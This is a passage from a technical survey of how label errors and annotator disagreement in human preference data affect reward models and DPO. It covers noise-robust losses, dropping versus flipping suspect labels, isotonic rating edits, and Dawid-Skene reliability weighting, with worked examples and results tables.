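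The paper also reports that "systematic shift" errors, which move a label up or down one level with equal probability, do almost no damage even when they affect every label. These errors favour neither response and never change which one wins, so the result doesn't show that training can withstand a bias towards, say, longer responses.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests shrinkage most directly. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs, and measured the average gap between the two responses' scores. Swapping 16.3% of the pairs halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 32.6%.

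Accuracy changed much less, as the theory predicts. For the smaller model, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A team that tracks only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal. The larger model fits the theory less well, because the formula implies the gap should halve by the time 25% of the labels are swapped, if not sooner. Perhaps training ended before this model had fully fitted the errors.

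As random errors increased, the reward models also relied more on length, an effect that the formula leaves out. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels no longer contained any information about which response was better. Random label errors can thus give a model a systematic bias, even though the errors favour neither response.

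Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half of the labels had been swapped, the reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen responses no higher than randomly picked ones. But the model trained on the half-swapped labels gave its choices higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were sound.

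### Training on a weak supervisor's labels

Errors that come from limited ability are harder to correct than random swaps. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied such errors by having a small model supervise a larger one. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to school mathematics problems written by a 2-billion-parameter model. They then had a second version of the small model compare pairs of the larger model's solutions, and used its most confident choices for DPO.

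In this and three similar settings, DPO improved the model little or not at all over fine-tuning alone, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did improve the same starting model when the labels came from checking responses against the correct answers.

A weak drift penalty let the model fit the errors in the labels, while a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes in its example solutions. Gao and colleagues had also found that a stronger penalty generally didn't reduce the harm from label errors.

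Ye and colleagues propose a different use for the same comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. The comparisons decide which example answers to replace, and the model learns only from the examples:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
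4. Where the new answer wins, replace the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round. If more new answers win, choose the most confident cases.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the revised examples, and repeat.

A wrong comparison can put a bad answer into the examples, but the model doesn't train directly on the preference. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, the examples should improve on average. The table compares accuracy on the mathematics problems.

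| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the small model's errors are systematic, while the correction assumes randomly flipped labels. The comparisons still contained useful information, because performance fell when they replaced answers without consulting the supervisor.

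The example answers were poor as well as the preference labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bad labels. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

Another version of the experiment used people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. But DPO with a weak penalty improved the model at first, as it had in the simulations with poor examples and good comparisons, so the hurried comparisons were probably still fairly reliable.

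### Where real errors occur

Papers on label errors often put the error rate of real preference data at 20% to 40%. Gao and colleagues compiled this range from earlier studies by counting every disagreement with a reference label as an error. The range therefore includes differences of opinion and mistakes in the reference labels.

In real data, the error rate also varies between items. Pan and colleagues note that labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content and on how the two responses compare. Ratings and rankings also contradict each other more often on close pairs.

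When some pairs are harder to label than others, a correction that uses the average error rate can correct too much for the clear pairs and too little for the hard ones. In this invented example, half of the pairs are clear and half are hard, and the average error rate is 20%.

| | Clear pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the better response | 95% | 70% |
| Error rate | 5% | 35% |
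| Observed share | 90.5% | 56% |
| Share after correcting for 20% errors | 117.5% | 60% |

The correction produces an impossible share for the clear pairs, and the gap grows without limit. It recovers less than half of the loss on the hard pairs. The error rate for the whole dataset can also be low even when most labels are wrong on one group of pairs, for example because few annotators can check a technical claim. The model then learns the wrong order on those pairs.

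Two experiments tested errors concentrated on close pairs, with different results. Gao and colleagues made errors more likely when the true rewards were similar, and found about the same harm as from uniform errors at the same overall rate. Wu swapped all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. The results may differ because the error rates on close pairs differed. In Gao's experiment, the chance of an error on a close pair approached one half but never exceeded it, so those labels became uninformative. Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which is much worse than what confused annotators would produce.

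Wu's other result is harder to explain. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, even though the loss gives such labels a lot of influence. If the model scores one response 3 points higher than the other, a label that agrees has a gradient weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a label that contradicts it. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that errors on clear pairs are harmless.

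Contested pairs cause a further problem because the minority's labels may be correct. Suppose 68% of people prefer B, 32% prefer A, and everyone records their choice correctly. A team that assumes 20% random errors and applies the robust loss will raise B's share to 80% and nearly double the score gap, so the model will greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

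## Experiments on removing or correcting contradictory labels

A corrected loss keeps every label in the data and assumes a single error rate. A team can instead handle labels individually before training. The four ways to do this are shown here for the person in the onion example, who rated response A 7 and response B 6 but then chose B.

| Treatment | What the team does | What remains for training |
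|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Removes both labels | Nothing |
| Flip the label | Reverses the label it believes is wrong, here the one from the ratings | Two labels for B |
| Edit the rating | Changes the ratings just enough to stop them contradicting the choice | Two ratings of 7, and the choice of B |
| Ask again | Collects more labels | The new majority, or nothing if there is none |

Dropping or flipping labels requires a way to find the ones that are probably wrong. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers usually compare that label with reward models' scores.

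### Finding suspect labels by a vote of reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the pairs in a different random order each time. For each pair $i$, they averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i,y_w) - r_m(x_i,y_l)\big]$$

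They call this average the preference strength. It was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other gave it. It was 0.0027 for a pair in which both responses asked nearly the same question about what kind of running the user had in mind. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response despite having trained on the opposite label.

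To check whether weak or negative strength indicates a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

The researchers then sorted the training data by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. After the researchers flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths, training on the same pairs produced useful models. Reinforcement learning using reward models trained with flipped or softened labels clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4-turbo, with smaller gains on ordinary requests.

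The evidence that the flipped labels were wrong comes largely from GPT-4. On the original held-out labels, the reward model trained without flipping did better. The researchers say this is because it had learned the annotators' errors, but that assumes GPT-4 was right wherever it disagreed with the annotators.

Like Cleanlab, the vote can't correct a bias found throughout the dataset. If annotators usually chose the longer response, all ten models will learn to score longer responses higher and will flag pairs where an annotator rightly chose the shorter one.

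### Dropping compared with flipping

A mistaken flag does more harm when the team flips the label than when it drops the pair. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, and the team flags 200 labels. The table shows what happens if 40%, 60% or 80% of the flagged labels are wrong. The last two columns estimate how many error-free labels would be equally informative, which is the number of remaining labels multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is their error rate. The same formula gives 360 for the untreated data.

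| Flagged labels that are wrong | Error rate after dropping | Error rate after flipping | Worth after dropping | Worth after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 24% | 392 | 270 |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 512 | 462 |
| 80% | 5% | 8% | 648 | 706 |

In this example, flipping the flagged labels is better than dropping them only if more than about 70% of them are wrong. If fewer than half are wrong, flipping adds more errors than it corrects.

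Methods for detecting wrong labels may not be very accurate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. With 20% of labels flipped on purpose, the average estimate was 0.473 for the flipped labels and 0.197 for the others. Because the others were four times as common, the flipped labels made up only about 38% of the sum of all estimates, although some of the rest may come from labels that were already wrong. The method therefore corrects labels partially instead of flipping them outright.

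*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the labels that the model contradicts. Its theory implies that any such method can detect an error from a single label per pair only if one response is clearly better. In its experiments with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Undoing the flips can't explain that result, so the method must also have changed something else, perhaps the influence of errors already in the data.

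In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared dropping labels with flipping them. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset. One method flagged a label if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' responses.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs dropped | Flagged labels flipped |
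|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The researchers tested five flagging methods, and with each they tried both dropping the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. Dropping gave the higher score in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets. The researchers found one reason when they read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses were then generic or made up, so neither deserved to win. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping made them wrong.

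The size of the gains is less certain, because the reward model that scored the results may rate responses similarly to the six reward models used to choose the data. Flagging a pair only when all six disagree with its label should be more reliable, yet dropping those pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27. The lower score may reflect variation between single training runs. Yeh and Li recommend dropping 20% to 30% of pairs, but one of the two methods behind that advice lowered the score on UltraFeedback at every rate from 10% to 40%.

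Dropping pairs can also help when the loss already corrects for label noise. When Yeh and Li trained with robust DPO, dropping the pairs flagged by the majority vote raised the score on all four datasets, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on HH-RLHF.

### Dropping close pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a reward model on HH-RLHF and remove the pairs with the smallest score gaps, whether or not the scores agree with the label. This keeps labels that strongly contradict the model's scores, although the voting method treats such labels as errors.

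They then trained a second reward model on the remaining pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. With all the data, Llama-2-7B's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses 80.1% of the time, according to GPT-4. With the 60% of pairs that had the largest gaps, the win rate was 89.8%. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 64.3% to 75.0% with half of the data. Random subsets gave at most 80.5% for Llama-2-7B and 68.8% for Mistral-7B. The subset results are the best from several sizes tested on the same 512 prompts, so they probably overstate the gain.

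Reward models trained without the close pairs chose the recorded winner about as often as the others, but gave it a higher probability. This added confidence may help reinforcement learning, where larger gaps between rewards have more influence, but it is not evidence that the dropped labels were wrong.

### Combining the treatments in DT2IT-MRM

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, combine flipping, relabelling and dropping to train a reward model for answers to questions about images. They clean public datasets in three steps:

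1. Several reward models vote on each pair. The researchers sort the pairs with negative strength and flip the labels of the weakest half.
2. The researchers' own reward model scores all pairs. They keep the pairs whose label matches its scores.
3. Several larger models compare the responses in each remaining pair, in both orders. The majority decides the new label, and the researchers drop the pair if the vote is tied.

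They then retrain their reward model on the cleaned data and repeat the process with more datasets.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own data | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| Own data and raw public data | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| Own data and cleaned public data | 929,000 | 80.5% |

The raw public data lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and cleaning turned that loss into a gain of 1.1. The cleaned mixture was only 1.4% smaller than the raw one. The experiment doesn't separate the three steps, so it doesn't show whether flipping caused the improvement.

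The researchers also tested a filter that compared two ways of scoring. GPT-5.2 scored several responses together and then each one alone, with a reference answer in both cases. Keeping only the pairs with the same winner both times cut the data by 17%, from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. This is fairly direct evidence for dropping pairs whose winner depends on whether the responses are scored together or alone.

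### Editing the ratings to fit the rankings

If a pair's rating and ranking contradict each other, dropping both may discard a correct label. Preference-Ordered Isotonic Score Editing (POISE), which Wang, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), keeps the rankings and changes the ratings as little as possible to fit them. They developed it for reward models that watch videos of robots. GPT-5-mini rated each robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5 and compared videos of the same task. It also rated and compared answers to questions about the videos in the same way.

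The paper gives an example with four items, whose raw ratings are 2, 1, 5 and 3.

1. Use the rankings to put the items in order from worst to best. Here the order is item 2, item 4, item 1, item 3.
2. Write down the ratings in that order: 1, 3, 2, 5. They should never fall, but they fall from 3 to 2.
3. Replace the two offending ratings with their average, which gives 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. If an average is lower than the rating before it, merge that one too, and continue until nothing falls.
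4. Round to whole numbers, with halves rounded up: 1, 3, 3, 5.
5. Return the items to their original order. The corrected ratings are 3, 1, 5 and 3.

Only item 1 has changed, from 2 to 3. Before rounding, the procedure solves

$$\min_{s'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}(s'_i - s_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le \dots \le s'_m$$

where $s_i$ is the raw rating of the item in position $i$ from the bottom, $s'_i$ is its new rating and $m$ is the number of items. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. In the example, averaging changes two ratings by 0.5 each, so the sum of squares is 0.5. Swapping the 3 and the 2 would also remove the contradiction, but the sum would be 2.

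If the rankings match the order of the true ratings, the result before rounding is never further from the truth than the raw ratings. Suppose the true ratings, from worst to best, are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The squared error of the raw ratings is 2, and averaging lowers it to 0.5. Rounding then raises it to 1.

POISE reduced reversals in the training data from 20.15% to 0 by construction, but the two formats can still disagree. In the example, item 1 still beats item 4 in the rankings, but their ratings are now equal, so the reversal has become a tie conflict. If three items ranked from worst to best have ratings of 4, 3 and 2, all three ratings become 3.

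The better test is how a model performs after training. GPT-5-mini had written an explanation for every rating, and the explanation might not fit if the rating was edited. The researchers therefore left the edited ratings out of the first training stage and used them only for reinforcement learning. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. Consistency is the percentage of test pairs on which the model's ratings and comparisons agree, and the overall score measures how well its judgments match human labels.

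| First stage | Reinforcement learning | Overall score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings and rankings | None | 77.09 | 64.81 |
| Unedited ratings, raw rankings | None | 76.59 | 67.08 |
| Unedited ratings, raw rankings | Edited ratings | 77.96 | 71.90 |
| Unedited ratings, rankings that needed no repair | Edited ratings and repaired rankings | 77.53 | 69.79 |
| Raw ratings, rankings that needed no repair | Repaired rankings | 75.48 | 64.94 |

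The researchers cleaned the rankings in the last two rows and left the ratings raw in the last row. The first stage then used only rankings that needed no repair, and reinforcement learning used the repaired ones.

The full method raised consistency by 7.1 points and the overall score by 0.9. But the model trained on raw data had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison mixes the effects of editing and extra training. The second row effectively tests dropping ratings instead of editing them, because that model never saw the 5,945 ratings (6.6% of the total) that POISE had edited. Dropping them raised consistency by 2.3 points and lowered the overall score by 0.5. A run with reinforcement learning on the raw versions of those ratings would show what editing adds, but the paper doesn't report one.

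Cleaning both the rankings and the ratings gave a lower overall score and less consistency than cleaning the ratings alone. The researchers suggest that the raw rankings were more varied, but they didn't test this separately. Applying TrustJudge's averaging to the training labels didn't help either, and lowered consistency to 62.02.

POISE depends on the rankings being right. As evidence, the researchers report that on 1,000 test items that people had also judged, their model's comparisons correlated with human preferences at 0.55 and its ratings at 0.42. This advantage may not hold for chat responses, since Tripathi and colleagues found that style sways AI judges' comparisons much more than their ratings. Suppose a judge correctly rates an accurate response 4 and a confident but wrong one 2, but prefers the wrong one when comparing the two. POISE would give both a 3 and erase the correct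 distinction.

The method also needs rankings without cycles. The robot data had at most three items per group, so fewer than 1% of groups had a cycle, and experts relabelled those. Cycles will be more common in larger groups. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, handles cycles in human rankings of five responses by merging all the responses in a cycle into a tie. This requires no expert, but it discards any real order among those responses.

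### Asking again

Collecting new labels is the only treatment that adds information. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhD-level training ranked research reports independently, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, and the researchers discarded the cases that were still unresolved. The higher agreement isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because annotators may defer to a confident colleague. Discussion is most useful when someone has missed an error that can be checked.

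More independent votes help if the team only wants to know which response most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer B, the majority of three votes will favor B 78% of the time, and the majority of nine will favor it 90% of the time. Estimating the vote share itself takes many more votes. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair when the share is between 30% and 70%, depending on the confidence level.

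Human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, so the total was below about $350,000. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model. But 290,000 pairs from the curated set were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from checking pairs than from collecting more of them.

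### Disagreement that isn't an error

Cleaning makes sense if contradictory labels are mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between annotators are differences in taste or judgment. They studied MultiPref, which has four human labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

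The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded possible causes, often several for one pair. The table lists the main ones.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

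One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53, so people might disagree about which is better. However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length can seem to explain a choice that was a guess. Giving annotators the same items again would show which preferences are stable.

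If people's preferences really differ, filtering makes a reward model too confident. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more detailed response in a certain type of pair, and three people label each pair.

| Training labels | Share for the detailed response | Score gap | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 70% | 0.85 | 100% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 1.29 | 100% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 92.7% | 2.54 | 37% |

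Keeping only unanimous pairs triples the gap. With $n$ annotators, it multiplies the gap by $n$, because

$$\log\frac{p^n}{(1-p)^n} = n\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the detailed response. If everyone actually prefers that response and 30% of votes are slips, the filter brings the model closer to the truth. If 30% of people really want a short answer, it nearly removes their preference. As with the robust loss, the votes alone can't show which is the case.

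Filtering out items on which annotators disagree widely is common. Both the original release of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference do this.

Zhang and colleagues found the expected overconfidence in trained models. The average score gap from a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings was 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 1.34 for pairs on which they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. The model thus scored strongly contested pairs much more like clear wins than ties.

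Relabelling with an AI judge may have the same effect. The judge the researchers tested named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A team that used this judge to settle disagreements would adopt its preference for compliance.

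### Training on the disagreement

The simplest alternative to cleaning is to keep the vote share as a soft label. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses then settles at the log-odds of the share, which is 1.10 if three of four annotators choose B. Four votes give only a rough estimate of the share for one pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so it doesn't need the 28 to 97 labels per pair that Lin and colleagues calculated.

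Soft labels have worked less well than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every individual MultiPref vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels. Its predictions became more cautious on all pairs, even those with high agreement, where the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. But the gap between its scores for the two responses still couldn't identify the contested pairs, scoring 0.44 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

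A single score per response also can't distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs that nobody has a strong opinion about, since the gap between the two scores should be near zero in both cases. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict an average score and a spread for each response. The spread should be wide when some people love the response and others hate it. This model identified contested pairs somewhat better than the ordinary one, at 0.62, and predicted individual choices just as accurately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea and trains on vote shares from four datasets.

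Even an accurate spread doesn't show who prefers what. If 70% of users want detail and 30% want a short answer, a model trained for the average user will give everyone detail. Separate reward models for different groups, or one that adapts to each user, could serve both, but the team would have to record who gave each label, collect enough labels from every group and know which group a new user belongs to. Much of the earlier research on such models used simulated disagreements, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle real ones.

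A written rule may be better than any vote for some contested pairs. A developer might decide that the model should refuse if any annotator thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The developer can then relabel those pairs according to the rule, but has to change its evaluation too. In WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts that one model had answered with a clarifying question. The judge marked that reply as the loser for five of them.

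## Weighting each source by its estimated reliability

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless crowdworker equally. If a team knew how often each source was right, it could keep all the labels and give the better sources more weight. The team doesn't have the correct labels to check against, but in the 1970s statisticians found a way to estimate each source's accuracy without them. Several groups have recently applied this method to preference labels and AI judges. It depends on sources making their mistakes independently, and AI judges often don't.

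### The Dawid-Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studies errors in patient records for which nobody knew the true answer. Applied to preference labels, the method assumes that every pair has one true label (A, tie or B). Each source $j$ has a table of nine probabilities, in which the entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the source gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The method also estimates $\pi_t$, the share of all pairs whose true label is $t$.

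The method alternates between two steps. One uses the current tables to calculate $\gamma_{it}$, the probability that the true label of pair $i$ is $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that source $j$ gave to pair $i$. The other step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the tables and the shares:

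$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_{it}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The sums in a source's table cover only the pairs it labelled. As the user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, points out, it is fairly easy to allow for sources that skip some items.

Suppose two people and an AI judge label five pairs, and the team always calls the longer response A. The vote shares are the starting guess.

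| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | AI judge | Starting guess (A / tie / B) | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| 2 | B | B | B | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| 3 | tie | tie | A | 33 / 67 / 0% | 14 / 86 / 0% |
| 4 | B | B | A | 33 / 0 / 67% | 12 / 0 / 88% |
| 5 | B | tie | A | 33 / 33 / 33% | 31 / 46 / 23% |

Re-estimating the tables starts with adding up the starting guesses, which come to 2 pairs for A, 1 for a tie and 2 for B, so the shares $\pi$ are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two expected B pairs consist of all of pair 2, two thirds of pair 4 and one third of pair 5. The AI judge chose B on pair 2 and A on the other two, so its estimated rate of choosing B when B is correct is one half. Its estimated rate of choosing A is 100% when the true label is A or a tie, so a B from this judge is strong evidence and an A is weak evidence.

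Pair 5 has three different votes, so a majority vote can't settle it. Multiplying the shares by the entries for Person 1, Person 2 and the AI judge gives

- A: 0.4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.044
- tie: 0.2 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 0.067
- B: 0.4 × 1 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.033

Dividing each number by their sum gives 31%, 46% and 23%. A second update raises the probability of a tie to 65%.

The tables can show a bias towards length here only because A is always the longer response. If A and B are assigned arbitrarily, the same bias favours A in some pairs and B in others, so it appears in the table as random error. A team can also keep separate tables for each source's ratings and rankings, which would allow for an AI judge that often ties when rating but almost never when ranking.

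Dawid and Skene described their procedure as "slow but sure". Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, although the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. More importantly, the method has no correct labels to check against, so it rates sources by how well they agree with the consensus. That agreement reflects accuracy only if the consensus is usually right.

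### How many labels the tables need

With three possible labels, each source has six numbers to estimate, because every row of its table must add up to 1. On a 7-point rating scale, it has 42. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to seven by using the order of the scale. One number describes how well a source's ratings separate good responses from bad ones, and the other six are its thresholds between adjacent scores. This makes ratings comparable across sources, because a 6 from a strict judge can count for as much as a 7 from a lenient one.

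Ahn combined the ratings of five AI judges on summaries, chat replies and translations, and measured how well the results correlated with human ratings.

| Method | Summaries, 50 items | Summaries, all 1,600 | Replies, 50 items | Replies, all 360 | Translations, 50 items | Translations, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
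| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain average on all three tasks with 50 items, and better by at most 0.02 with all the items. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did about as well as Dawid-Skene on the full sets and clearly better on the small ones. The case for elaborate weights is therefore weak when the judges are few and similar in quality.

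### RGPO

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) applies Dawid-Skene to the human labels used in DPO. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, convert both differences in ratings and direct choices into the same three votes: A, tie or B. The method then has four steps:

1. Run Dawid-Skene on the votes and give each pair its most probable label.
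2. Drop the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
3. Give each annotator a reliability score $q_j$, the average of the three probabilities in their table of giving the correct label.
4. Multiply each remaining pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable annotators agree.

To calculate the weight, RGPO ignores tie votes and finds the share $P$ of the total reliability that supports A. The agreement is

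$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The final weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly agreement matters. With the default $\lambda = 1$, four equally reliable annotators produce a weight of 0.88 if they all agree, 0.59 if they split three to one and 0.50 if they split evenly. An evenly divided pair therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. Unlike a soft label, the weight also doesn't limit the score gap for a contested pair.

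The researchers tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labelled by 227 people, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data and model | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: with RGPO | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 43.7% | 46.6% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
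| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 77.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 36.7% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 76.9% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

RGPO raised scores in most cases, usually by one to three points. On MultiPref, it lowered Qwen's Arena-Hard score with both DPO and IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses (81.3% to 80.9%). On HelpSteer2, it slightly lowered two of Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 win rates that were not corrected for length.

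RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score with SimPO from 6.1% to 26.1%. But Llama had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so RGPO only made the drop smaller. The same is true of the 36.7% in the table.

The HelpSteer2 results are also weak evidence about weighting people, because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a substitute, so one "annotator" may be several people. They argue that use of the scale differs systematically between positions, which makes the substitute useful.

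### Whether the gain comes from the weights

Dawid-Skene labeled many more pairs as ties than an equal vote did. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Dawid-Skene may have helped mainly by dropping contested pairs, which other researchers have done without estimating anyone's reliability. A fair test would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the narrowest margins in an equal vote, but the paper doesn't report one.

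The researchers removed each half of the method in turn, using Llama and MultiPref. The Arena-Hard score was 45.4% without the agreement weights and 42.5% without Dawid-Skene, the latter slightly below plain DPO. Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene step, which both relabels and drops pairs.

They also tried removing votes that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses. This raised plain DPO from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. This filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%), while RGPO removed 19% of the training pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that RGPO is better at choosing what to remove.

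The annotators' scores also need careful interpretation. They averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, and most scores below 0.4 belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. A low score can also reflect unusual taste rather than mistakes.

All of the annotators were human. RGPO's results therefore don't show what happens when AI judges join the pool.

### Three AI judges against two people

Suppose two people choose A and three AI judges choose B. Each person is right 75% of the time and each judge 70% of the time. If all five make their mistakes independently and ties are impossible, the best weight for a source with accuracy $p$ is its log-odds:

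$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each person has a weight of 1.10 and each judge 0.85. The people's weights total 2.20 and the judges' total 2.54, so B wins.

If the judges share all their errors, the second and third only repeat the first, so their three votes should count as one, with a total weight of 0.85. The people's votes then outweigh the judges', and the probability that A is correct rises from 41% to 79%.

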